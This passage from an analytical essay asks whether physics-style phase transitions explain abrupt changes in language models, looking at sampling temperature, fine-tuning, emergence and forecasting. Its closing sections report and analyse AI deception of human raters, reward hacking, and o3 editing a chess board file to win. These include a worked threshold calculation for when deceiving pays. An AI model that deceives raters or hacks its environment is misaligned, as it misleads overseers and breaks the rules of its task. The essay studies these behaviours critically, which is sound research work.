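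Except for the training experiments, all of this work on exponents studies untrained networks. Ghavasieh and colleagues do not generally expect trained networks to stay near a critical point, because the task changes their behaviour. Finite-size tests of grokking, a change that occurs during training, have not yet produced exponents stable enough to identify a universality class.

### What the predictions needed

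The cases differ in how much the researchers knew beforehand and how much they took from the data.

| Prediction | What came before the test | What came from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable depth is proportional to ξ | The formula for ξ | The factor of six |
| The edge of chaos shifts by about 8/N | The direction of the shift, from earlier simulations | Nothing |
| Learning of descriptive properties is delayed in proportion to √K | The existence of a delay | The number of steps at which the change begins |
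| Convolutional networks have directed percolation exponents | The exponents, from other systems | The critical weight variance |

The prediction about depth is the strongest, because it held when the data set and training method changed, and the dropout experiments could have contradicted it. Schoenholz and colleagues could make it because they knew the exact distribution of the starting weights. Lubana and colleagues similarly knew every entity, property and rule in their language. The prediction that linear attention learns copying less abruptly than softmax attention does also came from a fully specified task.

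Nobody has such a description of the text used to train a large language model. It is unclear what to count as an entity or a property in ordinary writing, or which links a model needs before it can generalise. The percolation formula also can't list the abilities that a larger model will have, because someone must name a structure before the formula can estimate how its emergence depends on the data. Lubana and colleagues suggest looking for suitable structures in the public checkpoints of Pythia, starting with skills that depend on combining known facts in new ways.

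## Do trained models change abruptly with temperature or fine-tuning?

A language model of fixed size can behave very differently when people change its sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token, or fine-tune it, which means training the finished model a little further on new examples. The case for a phase transition is stronger for temperature, because the length of the text can serve as the system size.

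### What sampling temperature does

A language model gives every possible next token i a score z_i. At temperature T, it picks that token with probability

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / (sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j).

In physics, a state with energy E has a probability proportional to exp(−E/T), with T in suitable units. The formula for token probabilities is the same if a token's energy is minus its score. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0.

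| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

At a temperature of 1, the model uses the probabilities it learned in training. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely token, and at very high temperatures all tokens become nearly equally likely.

The analogy with physical temperature is exact for one token but not for a whole text, as Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024) stress in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*. Suppose a model starts a two-word text with "red" 60 per cent of the time and "blue" 40 per cent. Any of ten equally likely words can follow "red", but only one can follow "blue". The "blue" text then has a probability of 40 per cent, while each "red" text has 6 per cent. A physical system with these probabilities would settle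 into the "blue" text when cooled. The language model picks the first word without regard to the second, so at low temperature it nearly always starts with "red".

Cooling can therefore make the output less probable overall. If the energy of a text is −ln of its probability at T = 1, the average energy in this example rises from 2.05 at T = 1 to 2.81 near T = 0. Cooling can't raise the average energy of a system in thermal equilibrium, but *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) reports such a rise in a real language model.

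### Does the change sharpen in longer texts?

At low temperatures, small language models tend to repeat the same sentence, and at high temperatures they write gibberish. To find out whether a phase transition separates the two, Nakaishi and colleagues generated 10,000 texts for each temperature and text length, mainly with the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. They labelled every word with its part of speech and measured how strongly a proper noun at one position predicts one later in the text.

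At T = 0.4, this correlation levelled off at a positive value as the distance between positions grew. At T = 1, it fell as the distance to the power −0.2, so a tenfold increase in distance reduced it by only about 37 per cent. At T = 1.6, it fell much faster.

The system size here is N, the number of words and other labelled items in the text. Nakaishi and colleagues calculated

τ = N × (variance of the share of proper nouns between texts),

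which has the same form as the susceptibility of a magnet. Below about T = 1, τ grew in proportion to N. Above that, it levelled off. They found the same pattern in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, in models trained on five other languages, and when they recorded only which characters were spaces.

Repetition explains why τ grows. Suppose half of the texts repeat a sentence in which 10 per cent of the words are proper nouns, and the other half repeat one with 30 per cent. The variance is then 0.01 at any length, so τ is 2.6 for 256 words and 10.2 for 1,024. If each word instead had an independent 20 per cent chance of being a proper noun, τ would be 0.16 at every length.

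This is a finite-size test, and the best evidence that temperature causes something like a phase transition. But the infinite limit is hard to take for a real model. At any temperature above zero, every token has some chance of being picked, and the context window holds a limited number of tokens, so the output will eventually leave any loop. In a long enough text, correlations should therefore decay to zero at every such temperature, as they do in a one-dimensional chain of spins. A sharp transition would require the context window to grow along with the text.

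Nakaishi and colleagues also argue that natural language itself is critical, meaning it lies at the boundary between the two phases. Part of their evidence is that the model predicts real text best near T = 1. That would be true without any transition, because the model is trained to predict real text at that temperature. Their results from partly trained models are more informative. τ did not grow with N at training step 16 but did at step 128, so the effect depends on what the model has learned.

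### Power laws and peaks without a critical point

The slow decay at T = 1 is weaker evidence of a phase transition than it looks. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, generated texts from an artificial grammar instead of a trained network. In the main version, each symbol splits into two, ten times over, to produce 1,024 tokens. They calculated the exact probability of every next token and applied the temperature formula. The dependence between tokens fell roughly as a power of distance at every temperature they tested, and the exponent changed smoothly with temperature.

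A simplified version of their grammar shows why correlations can follow a power law without a special temperature. The path between two tokens runs through the symbol they both descend from, and doubling the distance between the tokens adds only about two steps to it. If each step multiplies the correlation by 0.9, each doubling of distance leaves 81 per cent of it. A correlation that loses the same share at every doubling follows a power law, and a different factor per step would change only the exponent.

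However, the grammar did not reproduce the plateau that Nakaishi and colleagues found at low temperatures. Kühn and Rosenow do not rule out a transition in real language models, whose text has a richer structure than a fixed tree.

A fluctuation peak can grow with system size even without a phase transition. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes groups of language-model agents arranged on grids of different sizes. For one model, the peak grew as the grid's width to the power 1.75, the exact exponent for the two-dimensional Ising model. But these agents had almost no influence on one another. They shared a bias towards one answer, which vanished over a narrow range of temperatures. The paper therefore treats the match as a coincidence and the change as a crossover.

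Two other studies report a critical temperature for text from a single model, but neither tests the effect of text length. In *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, Sun and Haghighat (2025) treat each token's vector as a spin that can point in many directions. They keep only the strong attention links between tokens and assume the weak ones do not affect critical behaviour. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the energy of 1,024-token texts rose with temperature, and the curve bent at about T = 1.2, where the text turned into nonsense.

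Sun and Haghighat calculated from the shape of the bend that the matching magnet would have 5.9 to 7.3 spatial dimensions, with larger models at the higher end. They assumed that the bend is a critical point.

*Generative Criticality in Large Language Model Temperature Scaling* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026; presented by Xingyu Guo in Heidelberg that August) also treats tokens as spins, this time on a one-dimensional chain. Ruan and colleagues found a sharp susceptibility peak and a rapid change in the average token vector. The results held for Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, so the peak is unlikely to be a quirk of one model, but testing different model sizes is not a substitute for testing different text lengths. They say the resemblance to a continuous transition needs more study because text generation is not an equilibrium process.

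### Finding a change without an order parameter

Each of these studies had to choose something to measure, such as proper nouns or token vectors. Arnold and colleagues avoid this by comparing everything the model writes on either side of each possible threshold. If a text has probability p just below the threshold and q just above it, their main measure is

D = ½ × (sum of (p − q)²/(p + q) over all texts).

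D is 0 if the two sets of outputs are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. For example, if a model answers "true" 10 per cent of the time below a threshold and 90 per cent above it, D is 0.64. If the share rises only from 10 to 12 per cent, D is 0.001. A peak in D marks where the output changes fastest.

They first tried the method on the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?", with different whole numbers for T. D peaked at 42 for a Mistral model trained to follow instructions. It stayed flat for models without this training, so they showed no sign of comparing the numbers. The method finds abrupt changes whether or not they matter. For example, when the prompt was only a number, D peaked between 2020 and 2021 for the Pythia models, probably because their vocabulary has single tokens for numbers up to 2020 but splits 2021 into two tokens.

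Arnold and colleagues then varied the sampling temperature of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. For one prompt, D peaked at about 0.02, where the output stopped being practically fixed, and again at about 0.5, where it started to become random. They call the second change a crossover. A model that picks words by their overall frequency, ignoring earlier words, had a similar peak. Its words are like spins that don't interact, so its peak can't be a collective effect.

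In *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, Johnson, Huo and Li (2026) classified 12,000 texts from 11 models as repetitive or varied. The varied texts became the majority at temperatures between 0.43 and 0.56, depending on the model, and made up 93 per cent at T = 1. The entropy of this two-way split rises and then falls, which the researchers emphasise and compare to a population inversion in physics. The rise and fall adds no information beyond the change in majority, because the entropy of any two-way split peaks when the two groups are equal.

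Their experiment on the internal vectors of Llama-3.1-70B is more informative. They found a direction in these vectors that predicted how repetitive a text would be, even among texts generated at the same temperature. Shifting the vectors along this direction at T = 1 raised the share of repeated four-word sequences by about 0.26. Repetition therefore has an identifiable internal cause, but the experiment doesn't show that repetition disappears at a phase transition.

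| Study | What changes | Temperature | Length of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakaishi and colleagues | Correlation between proper nouns | about 1 | several lengths |
| Sun and Haghighat | Energy of token vectors | about 1.2 | 1,024 tokens |
| Johnson, Huo and Li | Majority of texts stop repeating | 0.43–0.56 | up to 300 tokens |
| Arnold and colleagues | Distribution of all outputs | about 0.02 and 0.5 | 10 tokens |

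The models and prompts differ, so these temperatures need not agree. But if one model has a single phase transition, different measures of it should converge to the same temperature as the texts get longer. Running all four measures on the same model at several text lengths would test this with fairly little compute.

### Fine-tuning and broad harm

Betley and others reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. "Emergent" here means that the harm is unexpectedly broad, and doesn't imply that it appears suddenly.

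The effect also varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in OpenAI's GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters and collected over a million responses. They concluded that the effect is "far from universal", so a threshold measured in one model may not exist in another.

Arnold and colleagues' method suits this problem because it can compare snapshots of a model from before and after each stretch of training. They had already used it on snapshots from Pythia's original training. With short prompts, D spiked at three points, but each time the output was almost back to normal by the next snapshot, so the spikes marked brief disturbances rather than lasting changes in behaviour.

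A peak in D during fine-tuning would not show that a model had become harmful, because a change in the length of its answers or the addition of code could also cause one. One solution is to label every answer as harmful or harmless and calculate D for the labels alone. If the harmful share rises from 5 to 25 per cent, D for the labels is about 0.08. If D for the full answers is 0.4, harmfulness accounts for about a fifth of the change. D for the labels can't exceed D for the full answers, because discarding information can't make two sets of texts easier to tell apart.

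A model's preference for a particular token can change abruptly during fine-tuning. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracked a 360-million-parameter model through 50 fine-tuning steps. Some token preferences drifted slowly, but in one case a probability jumped from 0.5 to 0.95 at step 9. The paper attributes the jump to the steep part of the softmax formula. That can only be part of the explanation. The formula is smooth, and moving from even odds to 19 to 1 requires the token's score to gain about 2.9 on its competitors, so the update at step 9 must have been large.

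### Johnson's tipping-point formula

In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo proposed a formula for when a model's answer turns from good to bad. They consider a single attention head and leave out the learned transformations that normally precede the attention scores. They also assume that the head always picks the highest-scoring token, so there is no randomness.

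Let G be the vector of a good token, B that of a bad one and P that of a prompt with a single token. The dot product P·G is large if the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. After n good tokens, the head's output is a weighted average of P and n copies of G. A candidate token's score is its dot product with this average. The scores of G and B are equal when

n* = exp(P·G − G·G) × (P·G − P·B) / (G·B − G·G).

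Suppose P·G and G·G are both 1, P·B is 0.4 and G·B is 1.05. Apart from a shared factor, the good token's score is 1 + n and the bad token's is 0.4 + 1.05n. The good token starts with the higher score, but each repetition of it raises the bad token's score slightly more than its own. The scores are equal at n = 12, and beyond that the head picks the bad token.

The timing of the tipping point is very sensitive to the vectors. It would come after 60 tokens if G·B were 1.01, and never if G·B were 0.99. This kind of tipping also requires B to be a longer vector than G, because otherwise G·B could not exceed G·G.

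This is a crossing of two smooth curves and involves no limit of infinitely many parts. The change is abrupt because the head always picks the token with the higher score. If it instead sampled between the two tokens at T = 1, the chance of the bad one would rise gradually from 35 per cent towards 51 per cent, even if every token so far had been good.

In that paper, Johnson and Huo checked the formula only against a numerical calculation of the same simplified head, which confirms the algebra but doesn't show that real models behave this way. Johnson told the science writer Colin Hunter that the work does not explain everything about these models (*The physics of AI hallucination*, 2025). *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) extends the account to many layers.

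After applying the formula to models on the scale of GPT-2, Johnson and Huo (2026) tested it in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* on seven trained models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters. They used three prompts, such as "Is the Earth flat?", and replaced the single tokens with averages over six desirable and six undesirable phrases. In 19 of 21 cases, the formula correctly predicted whether undesirable content would come immediately or later.

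This result is encouraging, but predicting "now or later" is much easier than predicting the sentence at which an answer will turn. The calculation also uses the first token of the model's actual answer. Johnson and Huo compared the result with coin-tossing, which treats the 21 cases as independent, but the cases share three prompts and several of the models are closely related.

The evidence from full-size commercial chatbots is indirect. Johnson and Huo matched features of the formula to published rates of harmful answers from ten chatbots, but did not measure those chatbots' internal vectors. They also analysed 207,443 chatbot messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The share of earlier content that was undesirable predicted the next message better than the user's last message did, and conversation length made no clear difference.

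They published the formula before this data set appeared, and they argue that competing explanations, such as conversations simply staying on one topic, do not fit the pattern. But some conversations may be worse than others throughout. In that case, the share of earlier bad messages would be a better guide than any single message, and there would be no tipping point. To confirm the formula in a large model, someone would have to calculate n* from the model's internal vectors before it answers, then compare it with where the answer actually turns.

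## Where does the comparison with physical matter fail?

Johnson and Huo's formula uses a few numbers, rather than billions of weights, to predict when a chatbot's answer will turn bad. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) use this kind of reduced description as their test of emergence. A system passes if a few coarse-grained variables predict its behaviour and "screen off" the microscopic details, meaning that the details add nothing to the prediction once the variables are known. Krakauer and colleagues think the evidence that language models pass is incomplete, and they give several reasons to doubt the comparison with matter.

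### A new description, not a jump

Krakauer and colleagues say that emergence never requires a sudden change. Engineers can build a bridge without quantum mechanics, and economists can forecast a recession, though imperfectly, from interest rates and unemployment without following every worker. Neither reduced description depends on a sudden change. A jump in test scores is therefore not necessary for emergence, nor is it sufficient. A computer program may do nothing useful until its author adds the final loop, and its performance then jumps, although nobody needs new concepts to describe it. By this standard, it hardly matters whether a jump survives a change of scoring rule. To show emergence, researchers would have to find a coarse-grained representation inside the network and connect it with the new ability.

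Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, and say the word "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- scaling, when adding generic parts produces an organisation with a simpler description
- criticality, when a rapid change, such as a phase transition, does the same
- compression, when the system itself makes use of a compressed representation
- novel bases, when the system finds a small set of building blocks for encoding regularities
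- generalisation, when abilities from one task help to solve different ones.

They don't say how many conditions are enough, so the list is looser than their minimum requirement of a compressed description that still predicts.

That requirement also needs a measure, because some coarse descriptions are worthless. One candidate is effective information, which Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi used to compare descriptions at different levels. It is calculated by setting a system to each of its states equally often and measuring how many bits of information the next state gives about the previous one. Suppose a system has eight states. From any of the first seven it moves at random to one of those seven, and from the eighth it always returns to the eighth. The full description scores 0.54 bits. Merging the first seven leaves two states that each lead only to themselves. This description scores higher,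 at 1 bit, because the differences among the merged states don't help predict the next state.

Merging all eight states would score zero, but *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) points out that collapsing everything into one state satisfies some formal criteria for a good coarse-graining. A useful standard therefore has to specify what the variables should predict, such as whether a language model will solve a certain kind of problem.

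### Where the structure comes from

A quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed. A single atom can't do this, and nobody designed, trained or selected the crystal to do it. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence, because simple parts with simple interactions produce complex behaviour. Any emergence in brains, economies and language models is "knowledge-in", because these systems absorb structure from a rich environment, and learning or evolution adjusts their parts one by one.

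The difference affects what a test score can prove. A language model's training text already contains grammar, facts and worked arguments, so a model that reproduces them may have developed no organisation of its own. In the extreme case, it would have an internal variable for every variable in its environment and no coarse-grained model. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that outward behaviour is never enough to establish knowledge-in emergence. They think it can still occur in systems that absorb structure, and their examples include flocking birds and Hopfield's memory network.

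I think they are right about behaviour, but they also say that claims of emergence get weaker as language contains more information about the world. That doesn't follow from their standard, because where a network's knowledge came from doesn't determine what form it takes inside the network. For example, a network that learns addition modulo 97 can memorise its training sums or find a rule that also works for sums it has never seen. The information comes from the same examples in both cases, but only the rule compresses it.

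A related objection is that the atoms in a crystal are interchangeable, whereas every weight in a trained network is different. The theory of spin glasses, or disordered magnets, was developed for systems whose parts differ in this way. Physicists can't solve the equations for one sample, so they average over all the samples that the same random process could produce. In a large system, nearly every sample has almost the same energy per spin, so the average is a good estimate of that energy for nearly any individual sample.

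The same method works when data determine the couplings. A Hopfield network of 10,000 units has about 50 million connections, set by the patterns it stores. Two such networks that each store 1,000 random patterns have unrelated connections but recall their patterns about equally well. A physicist can predict how well from only the load and the amount of noise, which are the two axes of the phase diagram that McKenzie reproduces. He adds that later versions kept the essential properties without Hopfield's unrealistic assumption that connections are symmetric.

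This answers the objection about differing parts, but the calculation assumes that the patterns are random, with known statistics. The weights of a language model reflect web text, and nobody knows the statistics of that text in nearly enough detail. The difficulty is that a physicist would have to describe the structure of the data before averaging over it.

### Is "scale" like temperature?

Krakauer and colleagues object that the "scale" on the horizontal axis of an emergent-abilities graph stands for a body of interdependent text, the changing parameters of a network, or both, whereas temperature is a single number.

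Parameter count leaves out too much to predict what a language model can do. Two models with 13 billion parameters can behave very differently. Temperature also leaves out a lot, since it summarises the motion of an enormous number of molecules in one number. That summary works because two samples of pure water at the same temperature and pressure behave alike once they have settled, whatever happened to them before.

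Solvable learning models don't have this problem. In the binary perceptron, the number of examples per weight is the only control parameter, and the overlap with the teacher determines the error on new inputs. The objection therefore applies to how people compare language models, not to learning systems in general.

Developers make the problem worse by changing several things at once. Suppose a skill needs a trillion tokens of training text, whatever the size of the model. A developer trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion, and a 100-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion. Only the largest model has the skill, so a graph against model size shows it appearing between 10 and 100 billion parameters. But the smallest model would also have acquired the skill if it had been trained on 2 trillion tokens.

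A larger magnet contains the same kind of atoms as a smaller one, but larger and smaller models in the same family may also differ in how developers filtered the text, designed the network and fine-tuned the result. McKenzie cites a survey by Berti and others, who note that new abilities can depend on the training process as well as on simple measures of size. McKenzie compares this with proteins, which may have a specific function only when they are in a specific cell. Developers also respond to failures. If a model is bad at arithmetic, they can add arithmetic to the training set for the next model, which is usually larger as well.

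Researchers can fix this fault in the comparisons. When a system has two control parameters, such as temperature and pressure, physicists often map its phases on a grid. A similar map for one skill, with five model sizes and five amounts of training text, would take 25 training runs. Using ten random seeds for each combination would take 250 runs, which is affordable for small models but not for the largest.

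### Evidence from inside the network

Krakauer and colleagues take some evidence seriously, especially the evidence that networks form internal "world models". Their main example is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Its internal vectors came to represent the board, which it had never seen. The board position is a good candidate for a coarse-grained variable because many sequences of moves lead to the same position. Anyone who knows the position and whose turn it is can work out the legal moves without knowing the order of the earlier ones.

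They still don't count it as established. They saw only weak evidence that the network uses its board representation to choose moves, and a later analysis found that the network may rely on a large "bag of heuristics", which would be much less compact than a single model of the board. In any case, the result does not involve a larger model gaining something that a smaller one lacked.

Another candidate is the experiment on BERT in which attention to grammatical relations formed as the loss dropped. Krakauer and colleagues liken this to a flock, where enough birds following local rules produce collective motion that a few variables can describe. They present the experiment as emergence through scaling, but the network stayed the same size and only trained for longer. The experiment supports their point about internal reorganisation better than it supports the comparison with adding birds to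 a flock.

Krakauer and colleagues were more persuaded by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on image networks. As networks get larger, their error on new data sometimes falls, rises and falls again, a pattern called double descent. Krakauer and colleagues don't accept this pattern alone as evidence of emergence, because ordinary linear regression can show it too. Guth and Ménard found that the peak in the error coincided with a change in how the weights vary. Before the change, the variance fell exponentially from one direction to the next, and afterwards it followed a power law. If the variance halves at each step, the tenth direction has 0.2 per cent of the variance of the first, whereas under a simple 1/k law it has 10 per cent. The network was now using many more directions, and its performance improved at the same time.

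Krakauer and colleagues also wrote in 2025 that language models had not been shown to have "emergent intelligence", their term for solving a broad range of problems with a few compact concepts. They treated this as a separate question from whether the models have emergent abilities.

Finding coarse-grained variables in a network is largely the job of interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. It has had some success with small skills. Its account of induction, for example, uses two attention heads to explain how a model continues a repeated pattern, and Baherwani and colleagues restored most of a missing ability by replacing the attention patterns of up to 16 heads. Such short descriptions are rarely possible for large models. Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic researchers who were struck by the "massive complexity" behind a model's responses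 even in simple contexts, and thought only an enormous causal graph could describe it faithfully.

A model's behaviour may have more than one short description. Interpretability researchers look for "circuits", small sets of components and connections that reproduce a behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that many different sets of connections can look like a single circuit under a coarse test, but that testing individual connections reveals the differences. According to the paper, treating one discovered circuit as the explanation overstates the evidence.

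How much this matters depends on the purpose. Pressure is a useful quantity even though many arrangements of molecules give a gas the same pressure. Similarly, if all the equivalent circuits lead to the same behaviour, a description that ignores their differences may still predict it well. The differences matter more to someone who wants to remove the behaviour, because cutting one circuit might leave another that also produces it.

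Researchers are also looking for variables that describe training as a whole. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (2026) derives an exact model for the simple case of a fixed input pattern, in which five averaged quantities predict the network's outputs throughout training. It leaves open whether similar laws exist for networks with billions of parameters. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) is more optimistic, citing solvable limits and simple laws for large-scale quantities as signs of an emerging "learning mechanics". It predicts that learning mechanics will become the physics of deep learning, with interpretability as its biology. The five-quantity model meets the standard of Krakauer and colleagues for its small system, but a law that predicts only the average loss of a large model does not explain any particular ability.

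### Training is not equilibrium

Most of the physics in these comparisons describes equilibrium, where a system's history no longer matters. Training starts from random weights, pushes them towards lower loss, and stops when the developer chooses. Networks trained from different random seeds can learn different rules, as they did when learning to turn statements into questions. Quickly cooled metal is a closer comparison than metal in equilibrium, since its structure depends on how fast it cooled.

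Training noise also differs from heat. It comes from using a random batch of examples at each step, and its strength varies with the weights. Suppose a barrier of height 4 separates two solutions with the same loss. If the noise acts like a temperature of 1 around the first solution and 2 around the second, the chances of escape are roughly proportional to e^(−4) and e^(−2). The network is then about seven times as likely to leave the second solution, so over a long run it spends most of its time at the first. An equilibrium formula with a single temperature would assign the two solutions equal probability if the loss had the same shape around each.

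This objection rules out some calculations, but physicists also study systems far from equilibrium. For example, Tamai and colleagues compared signals in deep networks with absorbing transitions, which occur far from equilibrium, and the equations for message passing follow an algorithm step by step. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) surveys other such tools, including Fokker–Planck equations, which describe how a cloud of possible weight settings drifts and spreads during training. It stresses solvable limits with an explicit range of validity. For a result from equilibrium theory, establishing that range should include checking that training reaches the predicted state. Lavie and colleagues partly checked this by training their copying networks with both an ordinary method and one designed to sample the equilibrium distribution.

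### Does the infinite limit have to be real?

Phase transitions are sharp only in infinite systems, but magnets and networks are finite. Batterman (2004), in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, argued that phase transitions are still real discontinuities in matter, and that nobody can understand them without the infinite limit. He was replying to the philosopher Craig Callender, who thought physicists take thermodynamics too seriously when they read its sharp transitions literally. Batterman answered that near a critical point, a steep curve doesn't even approximate a break, because smooth curves are smooth "no matter how sharp they appear".

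Batterman's other example was a dripping tap. In the equations for a continuous fluid, some quantities become infinite when a drop breaks off. Just before the break, the neck of a water drop has the same shape however the drop formed. Batterman thought the singular equations explain this shared shape, and that an account of individual molecules would miss it.

Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, agreed that the limit of infinitely many parts is useful but denied that it is physically real. He defined emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust compared with that of the parts or of smaller systems, and reduction as deduction from a more detailed theory. He argued that the two are compatible because physicists can deduce the new behaviour by letting the number of parts, N, go to infinity. A weaker version of it already appears at finite N, and this is the version that exists in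 the world.

Butterfield illustrated this with a simple function. For each N, let g be −1 when x is below −1/N, +1 when x is above 1/N, and Nx in between. Every such g is continuous, but the limiting function jumps at zero. If we ask only whether the function is continuous, the answer changes from yes to no at infinity, which looks mysterious. But g differs from its limit only in a strip of width 2/N, which shrinks as N grows. The range of fields over which a cold magnet reverses shrinks in much the same way. Butterfield considers the infinite version justified because it is convenient and accurate enough.

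Norton, in *Infinite Idealizations*, similarly thinks that people often mistake approximations of very large finite systems for claims about infinite ones. Batterman moved some way towards this view. In 2009 he gave mathematical singularities a crucial role in understanding some emergent features, but in 2010, in a passage that Butterfield quotes, he admitted that he had spoken "rather sloppily" of physical singularities and now preferred to speak of a qualitative change at a given scale. Butterfield's view seems better for neural networks, since a network has finitely many parts.

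Butterfield endorses Paul Mainwood's proposal that a finite system has a phase transition if its infinite version has a singularity, and we can add that the system must be large enough. A boiling kettle passes this test, but a square of four spins is too small. The infinite version need not be possible in practice. A big enough magnet would be affected by gravity, but the weaker, finite version of its transition appears at much smaller sizes. For the same reason, the lack of infinite text isn't a serious objection to a theory of learning.

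The test is harder to apply to a network, because a network can be enlarged toward infinity in more than one way. A Hopfield network of 1,000 units loses its memories at about 138 patterns. As the network grows, this memory loss becomes a sharp step at 0.138 patterns per unit. The number of patterns at which it happens keeps rising, so the network passes the test if we measure patterns per unit, but has no transition at any fixed number of patterns. To claim that a language model went through a phase transition, we therefore need to specify what would grow and what would stay fixed.

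Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021) give a more quantitative account in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*. They call the steep but smooth change in a finite system an "incipient singularity" if it would become a true singularity in the infinite limit. Nobody can be certain of this from a single size, however large, and some systems never develop a singularity at any size. They count a system as large if it has a range of temperatures close enough to the transition to show the universal behaviour, but far enough away that the system's finite size does not noticeably blur the measurements.

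Suppose the universal behaviour appears only within 10 per cent of the critical value, and a system of size s blurs that behaviour within a fraction 1/s of that value. A system of size 10 then has no usable range, while one of size 1,000 can be measured from 0.1 to 10 per cent away from the critical value. Exponents measured in systems that are too small tend to drift as researchers add larger ones. This may be why Bi and colleagues got such different exponents for grokking from different pairs of primes, although measurement noise could also explain the differences.

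## Does the analogy help to foresee new failures?

A developer about to train a larger AI model would like to know whether it will fail in new ways, what those failures will be, and when they will appear. The general comparison with physics helps only with the first question. Anderson argued that larger systems need new concepts, and Steinhardt's survey of other sciences makes qualitative change with scale look common. Both are reasons to expect surprises, but the developer can't use them to predict what the surprises will be or when they will come, just as someone who knows only that matter has phase transitions can't work out that water freezes or at what temperature.

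Steinhardt seems to use the analogy in this limited way himself. Another post in his series, *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, uses a thought experiment to arrive at a specific failure, deceptive alignment, in which a model with goals of its own behaves well during training because that serves those goals. He usually starts out sceptical of such thought experiments, and reflecting on emergent behaviour removes some of his scepticism but not all of it.

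### Steinhardt's two forecasts

In 2023, in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, Steinhardt tried to predict particular behaviours with two rules of thumb:

- If a capability would lower the training loss, it will probably appear in future models, even if current ones show little of it.
- As models get larger and train on more and better data, complex strategies tend to replace simple ones.

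The rule about loss fits few-shot learning and arithmetic, since both help a model predict text that contains examples or sums. It fits chain-of-thought reasoning less well, because writing out intermediate steps before answering made small models worse and helped only very large ones. Steinhardt explained this with the rule about strategies, because answering directly works best until a model can reason reliably. He already knew of all these cases, so they don't test the rules. We also can't use the rule about loss to predict which capabilities will come first. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models with nearly the same loss can differ substantially in what they can do.

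Steinhardt applied the rules to deception and optimisation. He defined deception as misleading the human supervisor instead of doing the task, because this earns at least as much reward. The definition does not require intent. He expected more deception as models got more data about the people who rate them, had longer conversations in which to infer a person's beliefs, and gained the ability to act outside the conversation. For example, if a model gets better ratings for citing sources that agree with the rater, it could open a fake account, post the desired answer on a forum and link to it.

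He used "optimisation" to mean considering a large and varied set of plans for reaching a goal, usually by weighing their long-term consequences. A model that searches more widely is more likely to engage in reward hacking, which means finding a plan that scores well without doing what the developer wanted. He doubted that training only on next-token prediction would prevent this. People write with plans in mind, and often about characters who have plans, so a model predicts text better if it can imitate planning. He gave a probability above 50 per cent that deception and optimisation would both lead to reward hacking in future models.

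He also argued that deception might appear suddenly. Suppose people rate answers from 1 to 7, and a good honest answer gets 6, an undetected deception 6.5 and a detected one 1. If a model's attempts to deceive succeed with probability p, their average rating is 6.5p + (1 − p), which is more than 6 only if p is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A rise in the chance of success from 90 to 92 per cent would therefore take the model from never trying to deceive to always trying.

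Steinhardt called this a phase transition, but added that the chance of success varies between questions, which would smooth the change. Suppose this chance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. As the average chance rises from 80 to 85 to 90 per cent, the share of questions on which the model deceives rises from about 1.5 to 12 to 43 per cent. This steep rise comes from a threshold in a single payoff calculation, not from many parts acting together. The threshold also depends on the penalty. If a detected deception scored −10, the threshold would be 97 per cent, so deception would start later but raters would rarely catch it.

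The forecast about optimisation looks accurate so far. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they can't beat. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but it hacked the environment in 88 per cent of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36 per cent of 123 runs. The models could do this because they had access to files as well as chess moves, the kind of broad choice of actions that worried Steinhardt.

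Models have also deceived people outside such experiments. Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of models acting deceptively. That supports the forecast, but a list of incidents can't show that training had rewarded the deception, which Steinhardt's definition requires.

Neither forecast was very bold. Steinhardt set no date, and his post already listed chatbots that misled users, including one that tried to convince a user that the year was 2022. He also derived both forecasts from what training rewards, without needing the physics. The physics might have helped to predict whether the failures would appear suddenly, but the studies he cited were mixed on this. Pan and others found that reward hacking emerged as agents became more capable, while Gao and others found that a related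 kind grew smoothly.

### Size or training method?

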